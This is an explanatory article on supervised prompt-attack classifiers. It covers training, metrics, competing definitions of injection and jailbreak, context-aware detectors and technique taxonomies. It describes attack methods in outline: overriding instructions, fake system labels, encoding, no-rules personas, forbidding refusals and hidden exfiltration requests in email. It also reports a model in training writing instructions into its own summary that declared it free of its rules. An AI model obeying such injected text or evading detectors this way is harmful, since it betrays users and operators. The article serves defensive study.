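# Why supervised classifiers struggle to label adversarial prompts: ambiguous definitions, scarce data and combined attacks

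## What a prompt classifier is asked to decide

A prompt classifier is a program that labels text on its way to a language model, usually as "attack" or "harmless". Companies put these classifiers in front of chatbots, email assistants and coding agents to catch adversarial prompts, which are meant to make a language model break the rules that its developer, operator or user has set. Most of these classifiers are supervised, which means that developers trained them on labeled examples. They are small and fast, and they make very few mistakes on their developers' test data but many more on prompts from elsewhere.

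### What the application reads

A large language model (LLM) receives its input as one run of text, but in most applications that text comes from several sources. In *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write the input as a triple ⟨s, u, d⟩. Here s is the system prompt, in which the operator sets out the model's task and limits; u is the user's message; and d is data, such as retrieved documents, web pages, emails and the output of software tools. The model should follow the instructions in s and u and treat d only as material to work on, but nothing in the text itself enforces that division.

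*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an application that summarises text. The designer writes a prompt asking for a concise summary of the passage that follows. The software appends the passage, here the opening of the Declaration of Independence, and sends the combined string to the model. If someone has added a sentence to the passage telling the model to ignore the earlier request and print a particular word, the string contains two conflicting instructions, and the model may follow the second.

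That added sentence is a prompt injection, which is text from an attacker that overrides the instructions of an application or user. An injection is direct if the attacker types it as the user, and indirect if it arrives in data the model reads, as it does here. A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that targets the model's safety training to obtain content the developer trained the model to refuse. The two overlap, and developers draw the line between them in different places.

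The application's developer can run a classifier on the queries the application sends out, or the company that hosts the model can run one on everything that comes in. Jacob and colleagues consider the host's task harder, because its classifier must also handle a huge volume of ordinary chatbot conversation, which almost never contains an injection.

### From labelled examples to a verdict

Building a supervised classifier begins with choosing its labels. The model card for *deberta-v3-base-injection*, from deepset, the company behind the Haystack software framework, lists two labels, "INJECTION" and "LEGIT". Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* has three, benign, injection and jailbreak. Meta reduced these to two, benign and malicious, in *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, after finding the aim of the separate injection label "too broad to be useful".

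Next, the developer needs training examples. For both versions, Meta combined public datasets of web text, ordinary user prompts and known attacks, then added injections it had generated and attacks from its attempts to break earlier versions. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes a detector trained on more than twenty public datasets, plus injections that the company wrote after studying papers and security competitions. In collections like these, a prompt's source often determines its label. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports detector results on 17 datasets, of which six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones.

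The developer then trains an encoder on the examples. An encoder is a language model that reads a text and represents it as lists of numbers. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best-known one, and all the detectors just named use a later relative, Microsoft's DeBERTa. The encoder has already learned general patterns of language from a great deal of unlabelled text. The developer adds a final layer that turns its numbers into one score per label, and runs the labelled examples through the whole thing. After each batch the training software computes a loss, normally cross-entropy:

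loss = −ln(probability the classifier gave to the correct label)

If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01. If it gives a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. The software adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats. deepset went through its data three times in batches of eight examples. For Prompt Guard 2, Meta added a penalty to the loss for certain extreme scores on harmless prompts, meant to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text. The finished detector takes about 92 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics chip to check 512 tokens (words or parts of words). It can't accept longer inputs, so developers have to split longer documents.

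What comes out is a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to decide where "attack" begins. A threshold of 0.5 treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad, which suits an application badly when nearly all its traffic is harmless. Jacob and colleagues went the other way round: they fixed the share of harmless prompts they were willing to flag, then searched for the threshold that produced it. When they raised the threshold of Meta's first Prompt Guard from 0.5 to 0.99988, the share of harmless prompts it flagged fell from 2.9% to 1.0%. The share of attacks it caught fell too, from 22.8% to 12.8%. (They chose these thresholds using the test data, and concede that they should have used a separate validation set.)

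Finally, the developer tests the classifier on labelled examples kept out of training and counts how many it gets right. deepset reports an accuracy of 99.14%. Fomin counts 116 prompts in the test portion of deepset's dataset, and 115 out of 116 is 99.14%, so the classifier probably got one prompt wrong.

This procedure assumes that a prompt's text determines its label, but Meta points out that the same prompt can be benign in one application and malicious in another. A classifier that receives only the text cannot tell those cases apart, no matter how much training it gets.

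Cross-entropy also assumes that the labels are correct. The loss falls when the classifier reproduces a labeller's mistake, just as it does when the classifier reproduces a sound judgement. If the test examples contain the same mistake, reproducing it is also scored as correct in testing.

A supervised classifier also relies on future prompts resembling the collected ones. deepset says its dataset treats legitimate requests as questions or keyword searches, and it advises developers who find the detector "trigger-happy" to collect their own legitimate examples and retrain. Attackers have good reason to write prompts unlike anything in the training data, since those are the most likely to get through. A held-out test will not reveal these false alarms or missed attacks if its prompts come from the same sources as the training data.

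### Detection and technique labelling

The task so far has been detection, which means deciding whether a prompt is an attack. Technique labelling is the separate task of naming the method or methods used to build an attack. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) uses BERT for both, first to separate jailbreaks from other prompts and then to sort the jailbreaks into known types.

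The label sets for the second job are larger. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) divides jailbreak techniques into seven families, including persuasion, impersonation and fiction, and encoding the request so that it no longer looks like plain text. Damianakis and Psounis divide injections into six classes, which branch into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. An application that only blocks attacks doesn't need technique labels, but they help people who build defences and tests see which kinds of attack a test set contains and which it leaves out.

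How well a classifier detects attacks is a poor guide to how well it labels them. It can detect an attack that uses three methods by recognising only one of them, but to label the attack fully it has to recognise all three without adding any others.

The output takes one of these forms:

- Binary: the prompt receives one of two labels, such as attack or harmless.
- Single-label: the prompt receives exactly one category out of several.
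- Multi-label: the prompt receives every category that applies, whether that is none, one or many.

Developers do not always follow the definitions above. Meta calls its first Prompt Guard "a multi-label model", but by those definitions it is single-label, because the probabilities of its three labels add up to one and the model classifies an injected text that also uses a jailbreaking technique as a jailbreak.

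### What the scores measure

Suppose that 10,000 prompts pass through an application and 100 of them are attacks. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of attacks that the classifier flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, here 90 out of 189, or 48%. More than half the alarms are false despite the low FPR, because harmless prompts outnumber attacks 99 to 1. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 98.9%, but it is close to useless here because a classifier that never flagged anything would score 99%.

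All four numbers depend on the threshold, but AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against FPR at every threshold, does not. It equals the probability that the classifier scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers like AUC because they can compare classifiers without agreeing on a threshold, but it gives weight to thresholds that no one would use. On the test data of Jacob and colleagues, Meta's first Prompt Guard has a higher AUC than a rival called InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765), but it catches fewer attacks when the FPR is held at 1% (12.8% against 20.4%). In Meta's own comparison of the first and second versions of Prompt Guard, the AUC on English jailbreaks rose only from 0.987 to 0.998, while recall at 1% FPR rose from 21.2% to 97.5%.

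Technique labelling needs a different measure because a set of labels can be partly right. Micro-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, both calculated from the label decisions pooled over all prompts. If three prompts have five true labels in total, and the classifier assigns four labels, of which three are correct, then precision is 3/4, recall is 3/5, and micro-F1 is 2 × 3 / (4 + 5), or 0.67. Damianakis and Psounis use micro-F1 to compare a language model's labels for 300 attacks with those the first author assigned by hand. The score is 0.97 for the six broad classes and 0.92 for the finer techniques.

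### Trained classifiers, judges and probes

The detectors from Meta, Protect AI and deepset are often called traditional classifiers because of how they learn to label prompts. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers of a traditional safety classifier write a policy, use it to sort thousands of examples, and train the classifier on the result. The policy is never part of the input, so the classifier has to infer it from what the examples with each label have in common, and it needs retraining whenever the policy changes.

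An LLM judge is a general language model that is given the written rule along with a prompt and chooses the label that fits, without training on labelled examples. The developer can change the rule by editing the text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard falls between a trained classifier and an LLM judge, since the company fine-tuned it for safety classification but it still takes the policy as an input each time. This flexibility makes classification slower. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems and found that the median general model took 37 times as long as the median specialised one on jailbreak detection. LLM judges are also not always more accurate. OpenAI has seen classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

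Then there are probes. While a language model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe is a small classifier trained on those activations instead of on the text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google's language model, give the simplest version as

score = (1/n) Σ w · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the activation for token j, n is the number of tokens and w is a list of weights that training finds. The language model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. It does need access to the model's internals, which outside customers of a closed model lack. In every other respect a probe is an ordinary supervised classifier, with labelled examples, a threshold and the same assumptions. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly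 on long ones.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Protect AI reports 99.93% accuracy for its detector on the evaluation data used during training. On 20,000 prompts from datasets outside the training mix, accuracy was 95.25%, and nearly all the errors were false alarms. Recall was 99.74% and precision was 91.59%, which implies about 920 false alarms among some 9,900 harmless prompts, a false positive rate (FPR) of roughly 9%. On the test data of Jacob and colleagues, the same detector had an AUC of 0.705 and caught 2% of attacks at an FPR of 1%.

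Meta's own tests of its first Prompt Guard show a smaller drop. Meta measured AUCs of 0.997 and 1.000 on prompts from the training sources, and between 0.959 and 0.975 on three sets from other sources. Jacob and colleagues found a lower AUC of 0.874, but they counted only the model's injection label, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

Fomin's experiment is cleaner because it keeps the type of classifier and the pool of data fixed. A linear probe on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B model reached an AUC of 0.996 in the standard test, where every dataset supplied both training and test prompts, and 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training. This means the probe scored a random harmless prompt as more likely to be an attack than a random attack prompt about 4 times in 1,000 in the standard test, and about 88 times in 1,000 when the test dataset was left out of training.

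## When is a prompt an attack?

A labeller needs a definition of "attack" and enough information to apply it to a prompt. Developers and researchers use several incompatible definitions, most of which depend on facts that are not in the prompt.

### Competing definitions

Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and target, but they define prompt injection by how it works. In an injection, the attacker's text overrides trusted instructions because the model fails to separate them from untrusted input. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) calls this failure "instruction-boundary confusion". Because the two definitions use different criteria, a prompt can be a jailbreak, an injection, both or neither.

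Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection in 2022, draws almost the same line. The name comes from SQL injection, in which an application pastes an attacker's input into a trusted database command. In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024), Willison complained that people kept using the term for jailbreaks. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application has joined a trusted string to an untrusted one, a test he sets out in *Prompt injection* (2025), a collection of his posts. He concedes that the two overlap a good deal. Many chat applications keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, so a user who gets round those rules has both overridden the application's instructions and beaten a safety filter.

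*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also uses the attacker's identity to distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the attacker is typically the user, who controls the model's input directly. This helps distinguish jailbreaks from indirect injections, which come from outsiders, but not from direct injections, where the attacker is also a user.

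In looser usage, "prompt injection" covers nearly every adversarial prompt. Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, says he took injection to mean tricking a model into doing something bad, with jailbreaking as a subset, until an online conversation changed his mind. According to Pillar Security's *the terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two standard references still classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection: OWASP's list of the top risks for language-model applications, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Xia, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Threat of PROMPTS in Large Language Models*, drop the division between injection and jailbreaking because it produces overlapping categories. They sort attacks by the part of the input they involve, separating leaks of the system prompt from jailbreaks through the user's prompt.

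The security company HiddenLayer had the same problem when it built a taxonomy of adversarial prompts. Lu (2026), in *Updating HiddenLayer’s APE Taxonomy*, writes that "prompt injection" had come to describe delivery, behaviour, intent, impact and technique all at once. HiddenLayer now separates the attacker's objective from the technique, because an observer can see the prompt and the system's response but has to infer the intent. In Lu's view, even an instruction to ignore previous instructions means little without knowing what the attacker wants the system to do next.

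McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, argues that labels should track the attacker's intent rather than the wording, since a model can turn many different phrasings into the same action. This seems to be the opposite of Lu's view, but McHugh defines intent more concretely, as which tools the text targets, where the data would go and what would happen as a result. A defender who knows the system can often work these out. Two of the seven components in McHugh's model describe the environment rather than the attack text. On either account, the wording alone is not enough to determine the label.

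The definitions are hard to apply, even for Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection". In August 2026 he used it for an attack that tricked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, into unpacking an archive and running a malicious file from it. A reader objected that the model had never followed an instruction from the attacker's website. Willison (2026) agreed and reclassified the attack as a "confused environment attack".

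The choice of definition affects which attacks a purchased detector stops. Willison warns that a vendor may sell a "prompt injection" detector trained on jailbreaks. Such a detector will block a request for napalm recipes but let through an email containing instructions for an assistant to forward the company's sales figures to a stranger.

### Hard cases

The table classifies six cases using Damianakis and Psounis's definitions. They classify the system prompt and grandmother cases themselves, and the table applies their wording to the rest.

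| Case | Jailbreak? | Prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|
| A user extracts a confidential system prompt | No | Yes |
| A user asks a model with no system prompt to play a late grandmother who recited dangerous recipes | Yes | No |
| A user makes a bare harmful request, with no trick and no system prompt | Disputed | No |
| A security lesson quotes an attack | No | No |
| A user withdraws their own earlier instruction | No | No |
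| A model obeys a harmless instruction that it finds in a document | No | Disputed |

Extracting a system prompt breaks only the application's rules, since developers do not generally train models to treat system prompts as dangerous content. The grandmother request, by contrast, attacks only safety training, because there are no instructions for it to override. If an operator adds a system prompt that forbids dangerous recipes, the same message also becomes an injection. A labeller therefore has to know whether a system prompt exists and what it contains.

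A bare harmful request has the same goal as a jailbreak but doesn't use a jailbreak's methods. Damianakis and Psounis leave collections of such requests out of their injection data because there is nothing in them to override. The jailbreak label is no easier to apply. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that if every input that leads to harmful content is an attack, then asking a model to repeat a harmful passage is an attack too, though it reveals no new weakness. They find no universal standard for which prompts count as valid attacks and no formal definition of "harmful". Researchers often leave that judgement to another language model, which Rando and colleagues call circular. How bare harmful requests are labelled affects what a classifier learns. It can score well by recognising dangerous topics if they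 are labelled as jailbreaks, but has to recognise jailbreak methods if they are labelled as ordinary prompts.

The security lesson contains the attack word for word, but nobody is issuing it as a command. Damianakis and Psounis summarise how AI companies rank the sources of text that a model reads. The developer's hard rules come first, then system prompts, then the user's messages. Web pages, tool outputs, retrieved documents and text that a user quotes have no authority. A classifier that receives the whole lesson could recognise the attack as a quotation. But a detector such as Meta's receives a long lesson in pieces, and one piece may contain the attack without the surrounding explanation.

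A user who tells the model to forget their last request and do something else may use the exact words of a classic injection. Both instructions come from the user and carry equal authority, so the user is entitled to make the change. If the earlier instruction came from the operator, the same sentence is an attempt to override it.

Harmless instructions in documents are hard to label because a model can follow them as it would an attacker's. Someone built a demonstration chatbot on the documentation for one of Willison's software tools. When asked the meaning of life, it answered as a witty gerbil because the release notes included an example prompt telling a model to pretend to be one. Willison calls this an accidental indirect prompt injection, but Damianakis and Psounis's formal definition requires text written by an attacker. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that a model in training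 had added instructions to its own summary of its work, including a statement that it was free of the roles that bind other chatbots. Willison classes this among "self-generated prompt injections", although there was no outside attacker and OpenAI saw no change in the model's behaviour.

### Why some errors survive any amount of training

These cases support a general argument about classifiers that receive only the text of a prompt:

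1. Whether a string is an attack depends on who wrote it, what authority that person has and what the application is for.
2. A text-only classifier receives the string without those facts, so it treats every occurrence of the string in the same way.
3. Some strings occur both as attacks and as legitimate requests.
4. On those strings, the classifier must get some occurrences wrong.

Willison's sales-figures message is an ordinary errand if the owner of an email assistant types it, but an attempted theft if it arrives in a stranger's email. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) describes a detector whose training data has the same overlap. A language model wrote requests that a bank's customer might make, such as transferring money, and attack goals such as unauthorised transfers. The attacks had to be plain instructions with no special wrapping, so the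 wording of a request may not show whether the transfer is authorised.

The size of the unavoidable error is easy to calculate for a single string. Suppose a string arrives 200 times, 120 times as an attack and 80 times as a legitimate request. A classifier that always flags it makes 80 mistakes, an error rate of 40%. One that never flags it makes 120 mistakes, or 60%. Flagging it at random does not help: if the classifier flags a share q of the occurrences, it makes 80q + 120(1 − q) = 120 − 40q mistakes on average, which is lowest when q is 1. So every text-only classifier has an expected error of at least 40% on this string, however large the model and however many examples it learns from. More generally, if a share p of a string's occurrences are attacks, then

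lowest possible error on the string = min(p, 1 − p)

The lowest possible error on all traffic, called the Bayes error, is the average of this quantity over every string, weighted by how often each string arrives.

An unavoidable error can barely lower a detector's accuracy and still matter a great deal. Suppose an application receives 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks, and 30 of the attacks have the same wording as 270 of the harmless prompts. If the classifier lets all 300 through, it loses only 0.3 percentage points of accuracy, but its recall cannot exceed 70%. If it flags them all, it catches the 30 attacks and adds 2.7 percentage points to its false positive rate.

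The argument does not show that most errors are unavoidable. A long injection that names the attacker's own server could rarely be a legitimate request, so p is close to 1 and the unavoidable error is close to zero. Developers can also reduce this error by limiting where they run the classifier. If it reads only the incoming mail of one email assistant, nearly every instruction to forward sales figures to a stranger is an attack, so it can flag them all with few mistakes. A single detector that serves many applications and reads users' messages as well as other text has to give the same instruction one score across all of them.

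Existing detectors also make mistakes that they could have avoided using the text alone. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on instructions standing alone and on the same instructions embedded in a document, where even a harmlessly worded instruction was an indirect injection. The larger version of the detector gave the harmlessly worded instructions an average attack probability of 0.001 alone and 0.005 embedded. For instructions with harmful content, the averages were 0.105 and 0.072. The score depended more on how harmful the request was than on where it appeared, even though the input included the surrounding document. More varied training might fix that, but the errors on identical strings would remain.

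### Supplying the context

One way around the problem is to give the classifier the missing facts. The argument still holds, because it applies only to classifiers that receive the text alone.

Several recent systems judge text against the model's assigned task. *AgentWatcher* (2026) has a language model compare an agent's response with its task. If the response goes beyond that task, the monitor treats this as evidence of an injection in the material the agent read. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) looks for retrieved sentences that are incompatible with the trusted instruction and removes them before the model answers.

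Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AlignSentinel*, trained a classifier for the purpose. It receives an input together with the higher-priority instruction that governs it. For a user's message, that is the system prompt; for a tool's response, it is the user's request. The classifier then chooses one of three labels:

- Misaligned: the input contains an instruction that tries to override the intended task.
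- Aligned: the input contains an instruction that is consistent with the task.
- Non-instruction: the input neither reinforces nor contradicts the task.

The aligned label exists for cases like a writing assistant that calls a grammar checker. The checker may return advice such as "use active voice for clarity", which is an instruction from a tool but also what the user wants.

AlignSentinel uses the attention weights that a language model computes while processing the two texts, rather than the texts themselves. These weights measure how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. A model has many layers, each with many attention heads that compute their own weights. For every pairing of a token in the input with a token in the higher-priority instruction, AlignSentinel collects the weights from all layers and heads into one list. The simpler version averages the lists over all pairs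 and gives the result to a small neural network. The stronger version passes each list through part of the network before averaging, which preserves details that early averaging would blur. In the examples that Jia and colleagues plot, attention to the higher-priority instruction is weaker for misaligned inputs than for the others.

No existing benchmark had enough examples of all three kinds, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write one. It covers eight domains, such as coding, shopping and teaching, with ten agents in each. They trained on eight agents per domain and tested on the other two. The table gives simple averages over the eight domains, calculated from their results with the open model Qwen3-8B. A miss is a misaligned input that the detector does not flag, and a false alarm is any other input that it flags.

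| Detector | Users' messages: false alarms | Users' messages: misses | Tool responses: false alarms | Tool responses: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| DataSentinel | 49% | 49% | 14% | 16% |
| DeBERTa classifier, same training data | 13% | 17% | 1% | 5% |
| AlignSentinel, stronger version | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(Jia and colleagues also report their own averages, which are slightly worse for AlignSentinel on tool responses, at 1% false alarms and 2% misses.)

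The DeBERTa classifier is the most useful comparison, because it was trained on the same examples but received only the user's message or the tool's response. It did nearly as well as AlignSentinel on tool responses, so the text alone must usually have been enough to determine the label. In one example, the injected text proposes a resale scam, which would look odd coming from any shopping tool. The classifier did much worse on users' messages, where the label depends on whether a request complies with the system prompt or contradicts it, because it never received the system prompt.

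Prompt Guard 2's 98% miss rate is partly a matter of definition. Meta trained it to recognise known attack patterns, and many of the misaligned messages contain none. One is a request for a coding assistant to write a function that checks for prime numbers, with infinite loops allowed. It counts as misaligned only because the system prompt tells the assistant to avoid such loops. Prompt Guard 2 also raised almost no false alarms, so its results don't support Jia and colleagues' complaint that existing detectors treat any instruction as malicious. The complaint fits DataSentinel better, because that detector tells a model to repeat a secret key and treats a failure to do so as a sign that something in the input interfered with the task.

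Most of AlignSentinel's advantage seems to come from the context rather than the third label. When Jia and colleagues merged the aligned and non-instruction labels and retrained the classifier, the two-label version did almost as well. The largest change on tool responses was in the teaching domain, where false alarms rose from 1% to 4%.

The method also worked well on IHEval, a benchmark that other researchers built to test whether models obey the right instruction, though with somewhat more errors. The stronger version made almost no errors on tool responses. On users' messages it had 3% false alarms and 4% misses with Qwen3-8B, and 6% and 9% with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Jia and colleagues then attacked their own detector, using an optimisation method to alter the injected text so that it would both control the model and be classified as harmless. Misses rose from zero to between 5% and 8%,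 but the altered attacks succeeded only 17% to 20% of the time, down from 41% to 49%. The search ran for only 50 steps per attack, so an attacker who ran it for longer might do better. Like a probe, AlignSentinel needs access to the model's internals.

### Conflict and malice

AlignSentinel removes the ambiguity about which instruction outranks which. Given the system prompt, it can distinguish a permitted request from one that breaks the operator's rules, even when the user's words are identical. It can also accept a tool's legitimate advice. But "misaligned" means conflicting with the task, and a conflicting instruction is not always an attack. The user who allows infinite loops, for example, may not care about them. The attention weights that AlignSentinel uses don't record motives, and an operator who blocks every conflict will block that user along with the attackers.

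An instruction can also fit the task and still come from an attacker. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies injections partly by whether they concern the same subject as the user's task. One of its examples is an instruction, added to an invoice, to report a lower total than the invoice shows. A defence that looks for off-topic requests would miss this instruction, even though it contradicts what the user wants. Willison describes a harder case, in which the documentation for a software package tells a coding agent to download some files before running the tests. The user has asked for the tests, so the instruction looks like ordinary preparation. The downloaded program steals data, but comparing the instruction with the user's request would not reveal this.

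Sometimes the user gives a document authority it would not otherwise have. In one sample request from *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, a user asks a banking assistant to pay the bill in a particular file. The assistant has to take the amount and the account number from the file, so a forged bill can redirect the money without contradicting the request. To catch the forgery, a classifier would need the real supplier's account number.

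A labeller can't compare a prompt with a higher-priority instruction when there isn't one, as when the grandmother request is sent to a model without a system prompt. The label then depends on what the developer trained the model to refuse and on someone's judgement of what is harmful. Instruction hierarchies also differ between companies. Damianakis and Psounis note that AI companies disagree about how much authority a model's own earlier replies should have, so an instruction in one of those replies could be legitimate under one company's rules and an injection under another's.

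## Which technique is it? Competing taxonomies and disagreement between labellers

A labeller who has decided that a prompt is an attack may also have to say which technique it uses. Researchers and companies have published dozens of lists of techniques. These lists categorise attacks differently, and labellers using the same list still disagree about individual attacks.

### Dozens of incompatible lists

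Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 taxonomies, standards and label sets that appeared between 2022 and September 2026. Of their 1,488 categories, 779 describe, at least in part, how attackers build the text of an attack. The other 709 describe something else, such as what the attacker wants, how the text reaches the model or how the attacker found the wording.

The same attack can have several correct labels, depending on the taxonomy. For example, an email might ask an assistant to send the user's meeting notes to an outside address, and say that the request comes from the system administrator. This is data theft in a taxonomy of goals, an indirect injection in a taxonomy of delivery routes, a hand-written attack in a taxonomy of search methods, and a claim of authority in a taxonomy of construction. A developer who trains a classifier on one of these taxonomies therefore can't test it on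 data labelled with another.

Taxonomies of construction also differ. HackAPrompt, from a 2023 hacking competition, has 29 techniques, while the benchmark Open-Prompt-Injection has five. A 2026 survey of attacks on agents by Wang and colleagues puts most hand-written attacks in one category, "manual template". The same word can also mean different things. In MHJ, a 2024 set of jailbreaks by human testers, "injection" can mean dictating words that the model's reply must contain. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, counts forbidding the model to refuse as social engineering, a term most people would take to mean persuasion. In *Attack Atlas*, Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues (2024) list instructions to ignore earlier instructions among their examples of jailbreak attacks, although these are the classic form of prompt injection. They also expected the taxonomy of threats to keep changing as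 people discovered new attacks.

Parker, Simpson and Lu (2025) joked in *Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering* that HiddenLayer was adding "yet another standard". They accept that one prompt will often fit several of their categories. They also point out that a prompt with no malicious intent can use a listed technique, and that a malicious prompt may use none. Labellers therefore can't tell from the technique alone whether a prompt is an attack.

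The table compares five of the schemes.

| Scheme | What determines the category | Main categories | More than one per attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damianakis and Psounis | How the attacker built the text | 6 classes, 34 techniques | Yes |
| Parker and colleagues | Features of the prompt, with the objective kept separate | Techniques, grouped into tactics | Yes |
| *Guarding the Guardrails* | How the attack gets past safety training | 7 families | Yes |
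| HackAPrompt | Mostly how the attacker built the text | 29 techniques | Yes |
| MLCommons | How the prompt manipulates the model | 4 families | No |

Even the names of individual attacks vary. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, used a language model to extract every attack mentioned in 932 papers, which produced 6,366 mentions. Standardising the spelling, merging aliases and removing duplicates reduced these to 2,521 groups. To do this, the team had to draw up more than 50 clusters of variant names by hand, along with rules to keep specific attacks from being merged into broad terms such as "gradient-based".

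GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) had the most names of any attack, appearing under 29 names in 376 papers. It is a search procedure that finds a string of tokens that makes a model more likely to comply when added to a harmful request. Iyer and colleagues count the procedure and the string it produces as separate attack groups, whereas Damianakis and Psounis label only the string because they don't regard a search procedure as a way of building text.

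Iyer and colleagues found the opposite problem in their own taxonomy. It has 507 categories at the finest level, and 60 of them contain ten or more distinct attacks each. The largest, for altered images, contains 126. Labellers can apply such a category reliably without saying much about how an attack works.

### What happens when developers merge datasets

Developers often train on many public datasets at once, since few are large or varied enough alone. Datasets are fairly easy to pool when their only labels are "attack" and "harmless", but technique labels are much harder to combine. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public prompt-injection datasets and found that they had no standard set of attack categories and that eight had no technique labels.

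The labels in the other datasets describe different aspects of an attack. InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents that use software tools, divides attacks by goal into direct harm and data stealing. SEP, which tests whether models can separate instructions from data, records where in the input the attack appears. Agent Security Bench has one set of labels for the delivery route and another for the wording.

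Pooling these labels gives the classifier inconsistent training labels. Some attacks in both InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench tell the model to ignore its previous instructions. In a scheme with one label per prompt, the InjecAgent attacks could be labelled "data stealing" and the Agent Security Bench attacks "context ignoring", although they use the same method. A classifier could reduce its training loss by recognising which dataset each prompt came from, but this would not help it label prompts from other sources.

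Allowing several labels per prompt removes that conflict, but a missing label could then mean either that a labeller looked for the technique and did not find it, or that the dataset had no label for it. Suppose that 300 attacks in the pool cancel earlier instructions, and that 100 come from a dataset that labels this technique and 200 from datasets that don't. If the developer treats every missing label as a "no", and the classifier can't tell the datasets apart, the loss is lowest when the classifier gives the label a probability of one third for each of these attacks. At a threshold of 0.5, it would not assign the label to any of them, even though all 300 use the technique. The developer can leave the unknown labels out of the loss, but only with a record of which techniques each dataset's labellers were looking for.

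Translating old labels into a new scheme does not fully solve the problem either. The "attention shifting" category in Liu and colleagues' 2023 study of ChatGPT jailbreaks can correspond to any of four of the six classes in Damianakis and Psounis's taxonomy, depending on the prompt, so somebody has to read the prompts again. Damianakis and Psounis kept the original labels only as background information and had 8,663 attacks labelled afresh.

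### How PIAtlas works

Damianakis and Psounis's taxonomy, PIAtlas, covers only how an attack is constructed. They hold the attacker's request fixed and ask which other parts of the text the attacker could change to get the model to comply. They identify six, based on a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction, and make each one a class.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Techniques | Example |
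|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 7 | Cancelling earlier instructions |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source of the text | 5 | Adding a fake system label or tool result |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text | 8 | Encoding the request |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 7 | Claiming to be an administrator |
| Scenario framing | The situation in which the model acts | 4 | Giving the model a persona that has no rules |
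| Output coercion | The form of the response | 3 | Forbidding a refusal |

Each class has a "signature", a test that a labeller can apply to the text alone, without guessing the attacker's intent. A text passes a class's test if the part that class concerns differs from what it would be in a bare command, and the labeller assigns every class whose test the text passes. Instruction manipulation is the exception because a bare command also passes its test, so an attack that fails the other five tests still gets a label.

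The labeller applies the tests in a fixed order:

1. Obfuscation
2. Structural spoofing
3. Output coercion
4. Scenario framing
5. Social engineering
6. Instruction manipulation

Obfuscation has to come first because the labeller must decode any hidden text before applying the other tests to it.

Suppose an email contains an encoded passage that, once decoded, opens with a label imitating a system message. The writer then says that the assistant is in a special maintenance mode, claims to be the company's administrator, and tells the assistant to forward the meeting notes. The labeller gives the email five of the six classes: obfuscation for the encoding, structural spoofing for the fake label, scenario framing for the maintenance mode, social engineering for the claim to be the administrator, and instruction manipulation for the command to forward the notes. Output coercion does not apply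 because nothing restricts the form of the reply.

For cases near a boundary, Damianakis and Psounis ask which part of the attack the words change. This gives rules such as these:

- Authority imitated through tags, formatting or fake tool output is structural spoofing. The same claim in ordinary prose is social engineering.
- A role assigned to the model is scenario framing. A role that the writer claims is social engineering.
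- Arguing that the model should not refuse is social engineering. Simply forbidding a refusal is output coercion.
- Asking the model to translate a malicious request is instruction manipulation. Writing the request in another language is obfuscation.
- Invisible characters that reach the model are obfuscation. Text inside a web page's hidden comments is not, because the model receives it as ordinary text and only human readers miss it.

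Labellers need finer rules of the same kind to tell the techniques apart. For example, a prompt asking for a story that must contain the attacker's desired output belongs to scenario framing, while one asking for an article or report that must contain it belongs to instruction manipulation.

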